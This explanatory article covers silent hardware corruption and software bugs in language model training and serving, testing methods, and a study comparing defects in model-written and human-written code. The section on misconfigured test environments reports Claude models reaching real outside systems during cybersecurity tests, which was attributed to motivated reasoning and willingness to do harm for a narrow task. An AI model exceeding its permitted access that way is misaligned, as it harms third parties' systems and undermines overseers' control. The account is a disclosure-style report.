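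Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, tested hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook, now Meta, and found hundreds of processors that silently computed wrong results. In their main example, a program that unpacked compressed files occasionally lost some of them, and the machine responsible had logged no errors. The engineers eventually traced the loss to one processor core, which always gave 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ but correctly gave 142 for $1.1^{52}$. When a calculation of this kind returned a file size of 0, the program treated the file as empty and didn't write it. Earlier research had focused on one-off bit flips caused by radiation and had rated silent corruption in processors a one-in-a-million event. Dixit and colleagues found rates orders of magnitude higher, caused by defects they could reproduce.

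Google's experience was similar. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported that manufacturing tests had missed a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. They warn that a small change to a program can greatly alter how reliably it runs on such a core.

Meta and Google have published figures on silent data corruption during language model training. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's log from training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption, which Zheng and colleagues put at roughly 1.4% of the hardware failures in the run. Six is a minimum, because the log can include only corruption that somebody noticed and diagnosed. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred once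 every week or two while it was training its Gemini models.

Lei and colleagues searched more systematically, using a detection system called AEGIS. It monitored training jobs at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents had caused a visible failure. The rate is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. The true rate may be higher because AEGIS checked only a sample of some operations. However, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

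### What faults do to training

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn after the machines failed tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both with the same data. A compiler fixed the order of all operations, so healthy machines produced identical bits and any difference came from a fault. To measure errors in single operations, they copied the correct results onto the faulty machine after each part of a layer, so that errors could not build up. In other runs they made this correction only after each training step, or not at all.

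The worst machine got 2.9% of the values in one type of operation wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. The error in the gradient, the set of derivatives that determines how training shifts each parameter, never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. When errors were not corrected, the loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly equal to the loss on the healthy one, but the parameters kept drifting away from the healthy machine's.

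Drift does not necessarily make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, and most of the models trained on faulty machines scored about as well as the one trained on a healthy machine. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a second healthy model trained on the same data in a different order. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped suddenly near the end of training, and the resulting model got 0% right on a reading task where the healthy model got 90.8%. On other machines such jumps came earlier, and training recovered.

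These experiments exaggerate how much of a large job would run on faulty hardware, because the whole model ran on a faulty machine, whereas a large job would have one faulty machine among many. They may understate how often a faulty machine makes errors, because the constant copying slowed the chips, and at least one machine made fewer errors when it was less busy.

Real faulty machines are scarce, and researchers can't choose where their errors occur, so others inject artificial faults. Tyagi and colleagues first simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 resulting error patterns. They then carried out 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models on 16 GPUs, reproducing on one GPU the patterns that the chip's own protection did not catch. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended with a perplexity (a measure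 of how badly a model predicts text) within 1% of the fault-free value.

The other outcomes varied with how often the defect took effect. At rates up to 1% of training steps, final perplexity was statistically indistinguishable from normal, but degradation appeared at 5% and above. Sometimes the loss jumped so often that training could no longer recover. In other cases it settled at a worse level without producing a NaN that would have revealed the fault, or looked normal while the parameters drifted. With the 16-bit format FP16 and a defect that acted at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with a normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of results were above 192.

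Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format FP8 as the most resilient, followed by bfloat16 and then FP16, but this ranking holds only for runs that finish. For the smaller model, 41.9% of FP8 runs crashed and 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity, compared with 16.7% and 11.0% of FP16 runs. A developer worried about releasing a model with undetected damage might prefer FP8 despite its more frequent crashes.

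The location of a fault matters as well as its frequency. A training step computes the output in a forward pass and the gradient in a backward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass of their models rarely had a lasting effect, while faults in the backward pass could cause serious damage. Software normally limits an oversized gradient $G$ by multiplying it by $\tau/\lVert G\rVert$, where $\tau$ is the largest permitted size. If a fault makes $\lVert G\rVert$ infinite, this factor is zero, and the step discards the work of every GPU in the job.

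Xia and colleagues found an exception in the forward pass. A language model's attention mechanism compares numbers called queries and keys to score how relevant each earlier token is. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to mix other numbers called values. In two models with 124 and 135 million parameters, the researchers flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers during 1% of training steps. Faults in the values caused large jumps in loss that mostly faded, because the network rescales oversized numbers and later correct steps repair the parameters. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Because the shares always add up to 1, a wrong score can't produce an oversized output, but it does shift attention to the wrong tokens, and training then adjusts the parameters to fit that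 error. An alarm for unusually large numbers therefore tends to miss the most persistent errors.

All the injection studies used small models and far more faults than would occur in a real data centre, so they are better evidence of which faults do harm than of how much harm to expect.

### Faults in use, and deliberate flips

Once a model is in service, no later training step can repair an error. A transient fault in the refund model's arithmetic affects one customer's decision, and a single wrong token can cause further errors in the rest of the answer. A flipped bit in a stored parameter affects every customer until the software reloads the model.

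Altenbernd and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on models in use. Li and colleagues found that the damage from a flipped bit depends on the network's design, the number format and the bit's position. Sun and colleagues found that language models were less resilient to random bit flips than researchers had assumed, and that larger models were no more resilient than small ones. Tyagi and colleagues put the size of that study at more than 13 million runs. A vendor measures accuracy on particular machines, so its figure may not apply if the shop's model runs on a machine with a faulty core.

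People can also cause flips deliberately. Dixit and colleagues mention Rowhammer attacks, which use some memory cells so intensively that they disturb their neighbours. A chosen flip can do far more harm than a random one. A model with a billion bfloat16 parameters has 16 billion bits, but only one in 16 is a highest exponent bit, and many parameters hardly affect a given answer. An attacker who knows the model can look for the few bits that matter. The survival rates from random injection therefore don't show how well a model would withstand an attack. Checking the stored parameters against a checksum, a short number computed from them beforehand, can reveal both accidental and deliberate flips, provided the attacker can't alter the checksum too.

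### Defences and what they cost

The oldest defence is to screen devices before use and between jobs. Cloud companies run stress tests and short training jobs whose exact results they know. *SiliFuzz* generates its tests automatically. It searches for inputs that exercise as much of a software simulation of the processor as possible, then compares the results of running them on many real cores.

Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic screening tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, because many defects appear only with particular operations and ranges of numbers. On eight machines known to be faulty, the GPU maker's diagnostic tests, which take hours, found two, while AEGIS found all eight. All eight machines had already passed screening, which biases the comparison against the diagnostics. Testing once before deployment isn't enough either. Of the 23 defective GPUs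 that Zheng and colleagues studied, a quarter failed before deployment, and 40% failed only after about a year. Restarting a machine can temporarily hide a fault. After Lei and colleagues restarted a faulty GPU, it passed every test but failed again a month later.

Checksums can test a matrix multiplication while it happens. If $C=AB$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then $C\mathbf{1}$ contains the sum of each row of $C$, and

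$$C\mathbf{1}=A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

The right-hand side gives the same sums by a different and much cheaper route. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}11\\15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}41\\93\end{pmatrix}.$$

If a faulty chip computes 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42 instead of 41, so the software can identify which row to recompute.

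Rounding also makes the two sides differ, so the software must ignore small differences. Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect the faults they studied this way. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that those faults lay outside the matrix units, where this checksum does not apply. Lei and colleagues reduced the rounding problem by adding up the checksums in a 32-bit format. With bfloat16 sums, an error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be caught equally often.

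Duplicate execution can check any operation, even one without a convenient checksum. The software computes a result twice and compares the bits. Both runs must add numbers in the same order, or the harmless rounding differences that make a language model's answers vary will look like faults. A permanent fault may also give the same wrong answer twice on one chip, so it is safer to do the second run on another. Duplicating everything roughly doubles the computation, but some versions add less. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, and AEGIS compares the original and recomputed results. It also uses idle GPU time to repeat operations whose checksums look suspicious. Ma and colleagues suggest having one spare worker repeat a different worker's calculation at each step.

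Xia and colleagues duplicate only the calculation of queries and keys, monitor the size of other results, and rescale the gradient. Rescaling helps because flipping an exponent bit enlarges a number only if the bit was 0. A gradient of $2^{-20}$ has the exponent bits 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left, a 0, multiplies it by 65,536. If the software first multiplies all gradients by $2^{15}$, the bits become 01111010, and the same flip divides the number by 65,536. The software removes the factor before it updates the parameters. Rescaling does not make a flip in the highest exponent bit less dangerous.

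The reported costs, as extra running time, differ by a factor of several hundred:

| Defence | Extra time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled checksums and comparison of repeated calculations | 0.86% | Lei and colleagues |
| Watching the size of parameter updates | About 1% | Altenbernd and colleagues |
| The same method, on other models | 11–12% | Xia and colleagues |
| Duplicated queries and keys, size monitor, rescaled gradient | 1.65% and 6.76% on two models | Xia and colleagues |
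| Checksums whenever GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Checksums after every operation | 684% | Zheng and colleagues |

The second and third rows describe the same idea on different software and hardware, so a published overhead may not apply to another system.

Monitoring the loss takes almost no extra computation, since training computes it anyway. Standard software skips a step if the loss is NaN, and in Tyagi and colleagues' FP16 runs this allowed training to recover in many cases where it would otherwise have crashed. This check doesn't catch wrong values that stay finite. Altenbernd and colleagues instead monitor the size of the parameter updates and recompute the last step when it jumps suddenly. In a test with the 60-million-parameter model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. However, the researchers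 switched the fault off during recomputation, whereas a real defect might still be active.

When engineers discover corruption late, they stop the job, remove the faulty device and roll back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. They first have to find the device and a checkpoint from before the corruption began. Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, repeats the suspicious steps on two groups of GPUs with identical data, compares their results where one group of layers passes data to the next, and searches in detail only where they differ. This lets training resume within an hour, and by mid-2026 ByteDance had used it in 40 incidents. The system depends on reproducing the fault, and some of the GPUs produced an error in as few as one in 100 million repetitions. Detailed monitoring can also hide a fault, as on two GPUs whose error rate fell when the researchers recorded intermediate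 results, apparently because the extra work changed the timing.

Even a confirmed mismatch does not prove that the hardware is at fault. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug in the training software wrote data outside its assigned memory, and a compiler error can look similar.

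## Finding software faults around the model

A wrong number in a model's arithmetic can also come from code, as the false alarm in AEGIS did. Training and running a language model involves three kinds of software. A training framework feeds the model examples and adjusts its parameters, a compiler translates the model's operations into fast code for a particular chip, and a serving engine handles users' requests. A bug (software fault) in any of them can make the model worse while the software keeps running.

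### Four kinds of hazardous bug

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* in 2016. The survey asks which bugs would be most hazardous if leading AI developers lacked the resources to prove their software correct and had to depend on ordinary engineering. It lists four kinds, all of which engineers have since documented: bugs that ordinary tests don't trigger, bugs that occur on only one platform, "Heisenbugs" that disappear under a debugger, and bugs that are hard to reproduce.

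Dormant bugs appear only at a larger scale or after a long time. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained normally on texts of a few hundred tokens but ran out of memory on the first step with texts of up to 4,914 tokens, because one operation's memory use grew much faster than the length of the text. The 2016 list also includes rounding errors that build up. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in the serving engine vLLM, which kept running totals in bfloat16 and so gave different results from the original model.

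Platform bugs, which are faults in code for a particular type of chip or system software, are common in serving engines. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 138 among the 929 bugs they examined. They also describe two bugs that are hard to reproduce. In Llama.cpp, parallel workers shared a variable that should have been private to each, so the result could depend on their timing. In vLLM, workers running different parts of a model failed to synchronise their random number generators. Anthropic had a Heisenbug in 2025, which changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. It was also dormant and tied to one type of chip.

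### Why nothing crashes, and why the right answer is unknown

Most operations in a model accept any array of the right size, whatever numbers it contains. Wen and colleagues found a framework that swapped the rows and columns of many weight matrices while loading the model gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so the swap didn't change their size. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks for stable training.

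A falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the data it receives. The training software for GLM-5.3-Flash left each reply's end marker out of the loss, so training did not teach the model when to stop, yet the loss fell as usual. In another run, which stored its weights in bfloat16, 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed kept their old values. Near 0.01, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight updated by only 0.000005 rounds back to its old value.

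A damaged model may still write fluent text. Gu and colleagues show a version of Gemma 3 adding up a sandwich order. It correctly worked out costs of \$15, \$3 and \$2, then wrote that the food cost 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 dollars.

Anyone can see that this sum is wrong, but testers usually lack such an easy check. A tester of the shop's refund program can read the rule and work out the right decision for day 12, but nobody can work out by hand what a billion parameters should be after a training step, or the exact probability of the next token. Many different replies may be acceptable, and a server that is working correctly can vary its wording even at temperature zero.

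A test oracle is a way of telling right outputs from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues looked for partial oracles in 102 bugs that produced unexpected text. They found five warning signs: garbled characters (37 bugs), incoherent text (20), outputs that differed between settings even with randomness switched off (17), abnormal length (15) and repetition (13). These signs reveal gross failures, but a bug that made the shop's model misjudge one more refund in every 50 might produce none of them.

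### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three bugs in the software that served the models.

The routing bug began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for a coming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing that accidentally sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The share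 peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

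The history of the compiler bug began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025 the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. However, the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. On TPUs its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic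 confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not say what share of requests this bug or the faulty TPU configuration affected.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the routing bug, when it affected the initial 0.8% of requests, lowered accuracy on those requests by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points. Engineers would need about 80,000 questions for each version to distinguish a 0.4-point fall from chance at two standard deviations. Even a test that large would miss the routing bug if its questions did not pass through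 the faulty router.

Other obstacles slowed the diagnosis. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Nobody at first linked the surge on 29 August to a routine change.

Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty TPU configuration, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed. It added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

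These measures did not prevent a similar episode in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one cause was a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

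### What the bug studies count

Several research groups have collected such bugs. An early study, *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), found 77 reproducible silent bugs among 1,168 reports about TensorFlow. Wen and colleagues cite a later study of 1,000 bugs in four frameworks, where 24.3% of the bugs gave wrong results without a crash.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong outputs from the compiler of PyTorch, a widely used framework. In one example, a small program should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive runs, but returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler reused an outdated version of the program. A test that ran the program once would have passed. Five existing test tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in the group's benchmark. Li and colleagues then altered existing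 tests using the patterns they had found, and discovered 23 new bugs, which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues examined 3,864 publicly reported bugs in the software that lets a model edit files and run commands. Of these, 2,343 were in Claude Code, 1,192 in OpenAI's Codex and 329 in Google's Gemini CLI.

| Study | Sample | Main categories |
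|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 116 silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler | Translating operations 37.9%, handling memory 33.6%, capturing the program 19.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 929 bugs in five serving engines | Crashes 65%, unexpected output 13%, failed features 11% |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 silent bugs in two serving engines | Engine logic 30.6%, model code 25.5%, low-level chip code 24.5%, numerical precision 19.4% |
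| Wen and colleagues | 61 problems in three training frameworks | 32 silent, 29 not |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,864 bugs in three coding tools | Functions 67%, usability 17.9%, compatibility 7.6%, performance 5.9%, security 1.7% |

The way researchers look for bugs affects how many silent ones they count. Liu and colleagues relied on public bug reports, and users notice a crash more easily than a slightly worse answer. Wen and colleagues tested each part of the software themselves, and more than half of the bugs they found were silent.

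Zhang and colleagues attributed 10% of the bugs in coding tools to the model's behaviour, compared with 21.4% to connections with other software and 15.9% to configuration and setup. These figures show where the tools' own code needs testing, but they don't establish that models cause only a tenth of users' trouble. Developers tend to report problems that block their work and to correct a poor suggestion themselves, and the study did not count ordinary model mistakes as bugs.

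### When the test environment is misconfigured

A configuration fault is a wrong setting in software whose code may be correct. Configuration accounts for 23% of the causes Liu and colleagues identified. These faults also occur in the software that runs tests, where they can invalidate the results or cause harm.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company running the tests with it had noticed. A review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, involving six runs. By September Anthropic had identified a fourth, and all four came from tests built by the same partner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers in a separate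 case at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so that case did not involve this fault.

The misconfiguration let the models reach outside systems, but it doesn't explain why they did so. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that outside testers must now verify the isolation before every evaluation and keep cybersecurity tests offline by default. Another new safeguard stops the task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gains internet access.

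### Comparing two implementations

When nobody knows the right output, a tester can run the same model in two independently written programs. Gu and colleagues automated this comparison for serving engines, using a slower but trusted program as the reference. An AI agent matches the parts of the two programs and rearranges their intermediate results so that the numbers line up. For each part, the system then computes

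$$R=\frac{\lVert X_T-Y_R\rVert}{\lVert X_R-Y_R\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $X_T$ is the tested program's result, $X_R$ is the reference's result at the same low precision, $Y_R$ is the reference's result at full precision, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator measures ordinary rounding error. If rounding moves the reference by 0.02 and the tested program is off by 0.021, $R$ is about 1. If the tested program is off by 0.2, $R$ is about 10.

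The system looks for the earliest part where $R$ rises above 1.5 and stays high, because the error carries into later parts. In the group's tests, 99% of correct parts stayed below 1.41, while faulty ones scored at least 3.13. On 17 real bugs, the system listed the faulty part among its top three candidates in 80% of single attempts, at about \$30 per diagnosis. It also diagnosed four bugs that were still open. The method needs a reference program and an error that recurs, so it does not suit bugs that depend on the timing of parallel tasks.

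Two programs can also share a mistake, as two chips of the same design can. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. They therefore require a reference that does not come from the code under test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no suitable reference program yet, so they did not judge its layers.

### Metamorphic tests

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 still knows that it must equal the sine of $\pi-1.2$. A metamorphic test checks a known relation of this kind between the outputs of two or more runs. Wen and colleagues don't use the term, but several of their checks work this way:

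- If a model trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, the exported weights must equal the original weights exactly.
- If training stops and resumes from a saved copy, the restored state must equal the saved state, bit for bit.
- If the software packs several documents into one sequence, the gradients must match those from processing each document alone, apart from rounding.

The check on resumed training found five silent problems. In one, the software failed to restore the count of completed steps. After the restart, the loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) applies a related idea during training, by deriving properties that common mistakes violate and checking them automatically.

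A relation between two outputs can hold even when both are wrong. For example, training with a learning rate of zero leaves the weights unchanged whether or not the software ignores the end marker of each reply. Finding that fault requires another check, such as comparing the training tokens with those produced by the model's official formatting rules.

The checks also need testing. Before loading a model, Wen and colleagues fill every parameter with NaN, so that any parameter the software skips is obvious. Where a check's tolerance might be wide enough to miss a fault, they insert that fault into a copy of the data and accept the check only if it catches the fault. Of the 32 silent problems, 29 were first found by their detailed checks and only one by full training runs, although the full runs were good at revealing crashes, stalls and instability.

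### Reference outputs and staged release

Developers can save a model's outputs for a fixed set of inputs and compare them with new outputs after every change. Library updates count as changes, because 27 of the 61 problems in Amazon's study were in software that the frameworks depended on. Comparing token probabilities within a tolerance is more informative than comparing text, because harmless rounding can change the wording, and a fault may shift the probabilities without changing the chosen token. Wen and colleagues describe an existing rule that compares a model's raw scores on a single prompt with a reference and requires a resumed run to stay within 1% of an uninterrupted one. The saved outputs must be correct, because otherwise new versions would be compared with faulty results.

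After the 2026 episode, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. One recent change, which told the model to keep its replies short, had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

In a staged release, developers give a change to a small group of users, compare the results with everyone else's, and widen the group only if quality holds. This limits the damage from a bad change and makes a decline easier to trace to its cause. For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic now also adds a waiting period before full release. But it already used small trial groups in 2025, when all three serving bugs got through. A trial of the original routing change might have shown little, because the bug affected only 0.8% of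 requests until engineers changed the load balancing more than three weeks later.

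## Comparing bugs in model-written and human-written code

When the shop asks its model for a refund program, the model becomes a source of software faults. Programmers, reviewers and the makers of checking tools have long experience with the mistakes people make, but some of that experience won't apply if models make different mistakes. One way to find out whether they do is to compare a person's and a model's versions of the same code.

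### The same function from a person and three models

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares human-written and model-written versions of 787,562 functions from more than 34,000 public software projects (285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C). A function is a named piece of a program that does one job, and programmers often describe that job in a short text called a docstring. For the refund program, it might read "Return True if the customer is owed a refund". Three models wrote new versions of each function from its docstring. DeepSeek-Coder, with 33 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion, worked in all three languages. The third model, from OpenAI, was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, with functions taken from an earlier dataset, and gpt-oss-20b for C.

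The functions came without the surrounding project and tests needed to run them, so the team used static analysis, which searches code for suspect patterns without executing it. Pylint checked the Python, PMD the Java and Clang-Tidy the C, and Semgrep looked for security weaknesses in all three. The tools' rules don't match across languages, so the team sorted the results into two existing taxonomies. Orthogonal Defect Classification groups defects by the correction they need, such as a different assigned value, an added check, a restructured calculation or a repaired connection to other code. The Common Weakness Enumeration is a public catalogue of numbered security weaknesses.

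These tools report findings, which are places where code matches a rule. A finding may be harmless, and the tools may miss a harmful fault. For example, all four would accept `days < 30` in the refund program, since nothing in the code shows that the shop meant `<=`.

### Shorter functions, and inputs that do nothing

The models' functions were roughly half as long as the human-written ones, averaging 6.6 lines in Python, 7.8 in Java and 11.4 in C, compared with 12.8, 14.1 and 26.4. Improta and colleagues suspect that the missing lines handled errors, unusual cases and invalid input. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and part of the difference could be that the models wrote more concisely. A standard maintainability score rated the models' code higher in every language, but this means little because the formula rewards short functions.

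The models' code was also more repetitive. The team replaced all names and values with placeholders and measured how well a simple statistical model could predict each token from the nine before it. Human code was the hardest to predict in all three languages. In Python it averaged about 0.95 bits of surprise per token, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the models' code.

The most frequent findings in human-written code were typical of large, old projects. Almost half of those in human-written Java concerned the algorithm, chiefly loops that keep creating new objects and functions with too many branches. DeepSeek's most frequent Java findings were data fields that it should have declared unchangeable and print statements left over from debugging. The contrast was weaker in C because people, gpt-oss and Qwen broke the same five rules most often.

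In all three languages, the models wrote functions with inputs that the code never used, though some models did this more than others. These inputs are called unused parameters and are unrelated to the parameters inside a model.

| Unused parameters found | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 27,000 | 33,000 | 112,000 | 213,000 |
| C | 17,000 | 23,000 | 88,000 | 53,000 |

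In Java, this was the most frequent finding in Qwen's code, with about 25,000 cases, and the fifth most frequent in DeepSeek's. It was not among the top five in code written by people or GPT-3.5.

The set-up may explain some of this. DeepSeek and Qwen received the human function's list of inputs along with the docstring, and some of those inputs may have made sense only inside the original project. GPT-3.5's Python functions averaged 1.7 inputs, compared with 2.3 for human-written ones, so it apparently chose its own inputs and had fewer to leave unused. Still, finding an unused input can help a reviewer. If the shop's program declares an input `is_gift` and never uses it, the model may have left out a rule about gifts.

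In their summary, Improta and colleagues report much higher defect volumes for AI-written code in Python and Java, but their totals show this only for Qwen in Python (574,916 findings against 429,247 for human-written code) and DeepSeek in Java (242,437 against 202,129). Failed attempts also distort the totals. DeepSeek returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python tasks, so those tasks could not add findings such as unused variables to its count.

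### How one rule reverses the ranking

The Python figures for people and GPT-3.5 show how much a comparison depends on the way of counting. Human functions had 429,247 findings and GPT-3.5's had 185,110. But the human functions were almost twice as long, so they gave the tool more code to object to. Multiplying the number of functions by their average length gives approximate findings per thousand lines:

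$$\frac{1000\times 429{,}247}{285{,}249\times 12.76}\approx 118\ \text{(people)},\qquad \frac{1000\times 185{,}110}{285{,}249\times 6.80}\approx 95\ \text{(GPT-3.5)}.$$

The human-written code still looks worse, but only because of a single Pylint rule, which accounts for 202,259 of its findings. Python programmers start a name with an underscore to mark it as internal, and the rule flags other code that uses that name. In large projects, programmers often use internal names this way on purpose. GPT-3.5 broke the rule only about 7,000 times, but it was writing isolated functions and had few internal names to misuse. Without this rule, there are about 62 findings per thousand lines for people and 92 for GPT-3.5.

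| Python findings | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Per function, all rules | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Per function, without the disputed rule | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Per thousand lines, all rules | 118 | 95 |
| Per thousand lines, without the disputed rule | 62 | 92 |

The ranking reverses only if both changes are made. Other rules are also disputable. For example, Pylint flags an unnecessary `else` after a `return`, which does no harm when the program runs. Dropping that rule too would give about 56 and 78.

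Whether to count findings per function or per line depends on what the shorter functions do. The shop needs one refund program whatever its length, so if both versions do the whole job, findings per function is the fairer measure. If the model's version is short because it never checks for a missing delivery date, its low count per function doesn't show that the code is better. Nobody knows how often each case occurs in this dataset, because nobody tested whether the functions work.

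Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms mostly cancel out, since the same tool checked every author's code in a given language. They make an exception for rules that interact with an author's style, such as the underscore rule. That exception covers nearly half of the findings in human-written Python code.

### Security findings by language

In Python and Java, Semgrep flagged a larger share of every model's functions than of human-written ones, although the difference for Qwen in Python was tiny. In C, the share was higher than for human-written functions for some models and lower for others.

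| Functions with a security finding | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Much of the difference in Python comes from command injection. A program with this weakness passes text from outside to the operating system, which may execute part of it as a command. Semgrep found 2,243 cases in human code, 13,419 in GPT-3.5's, 10,908 in DeepSeek's and about 7,300 in Qwen's. Human code had far more findings of another kind, 13,157 cases of poor checks for unusual conditions. Semgrep gave almost all of these its lowest severity rating.

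In Java, the models often wrote sensitive information to log files or left debugging code in place. These two weaknesses made up 62% of the security findings in DeepSeek's code. Semgrep rated 889 findings as severe in the human code and 1,409 in Qwen's. GPT-3.5's code had about seven times as many severe findings as the human code, and DeepSeek's had about eleven times as many.

C leaves memory management to the programmer, so a program can write more data into a reserved space than fits there. These buffer overflows accounted for half of the security findings in human-written C code. Code from all the models had fewer of them but more race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the order of events. For example, someone might swap a file after a program has checked it and before the program opens it. Two of the three models also produced at least about twice as many command injections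 as people did.

| Findings in C | People | gpt-oss | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
| Race condition | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |
| Command injection | 598 | 1,088 | 1,450 | 615 |
| All findings rated severe | 13,565 | 5,941 | 11,491 | 6,580 |
| Buffer overflows per thousand lines (approximate) | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 4.1 |

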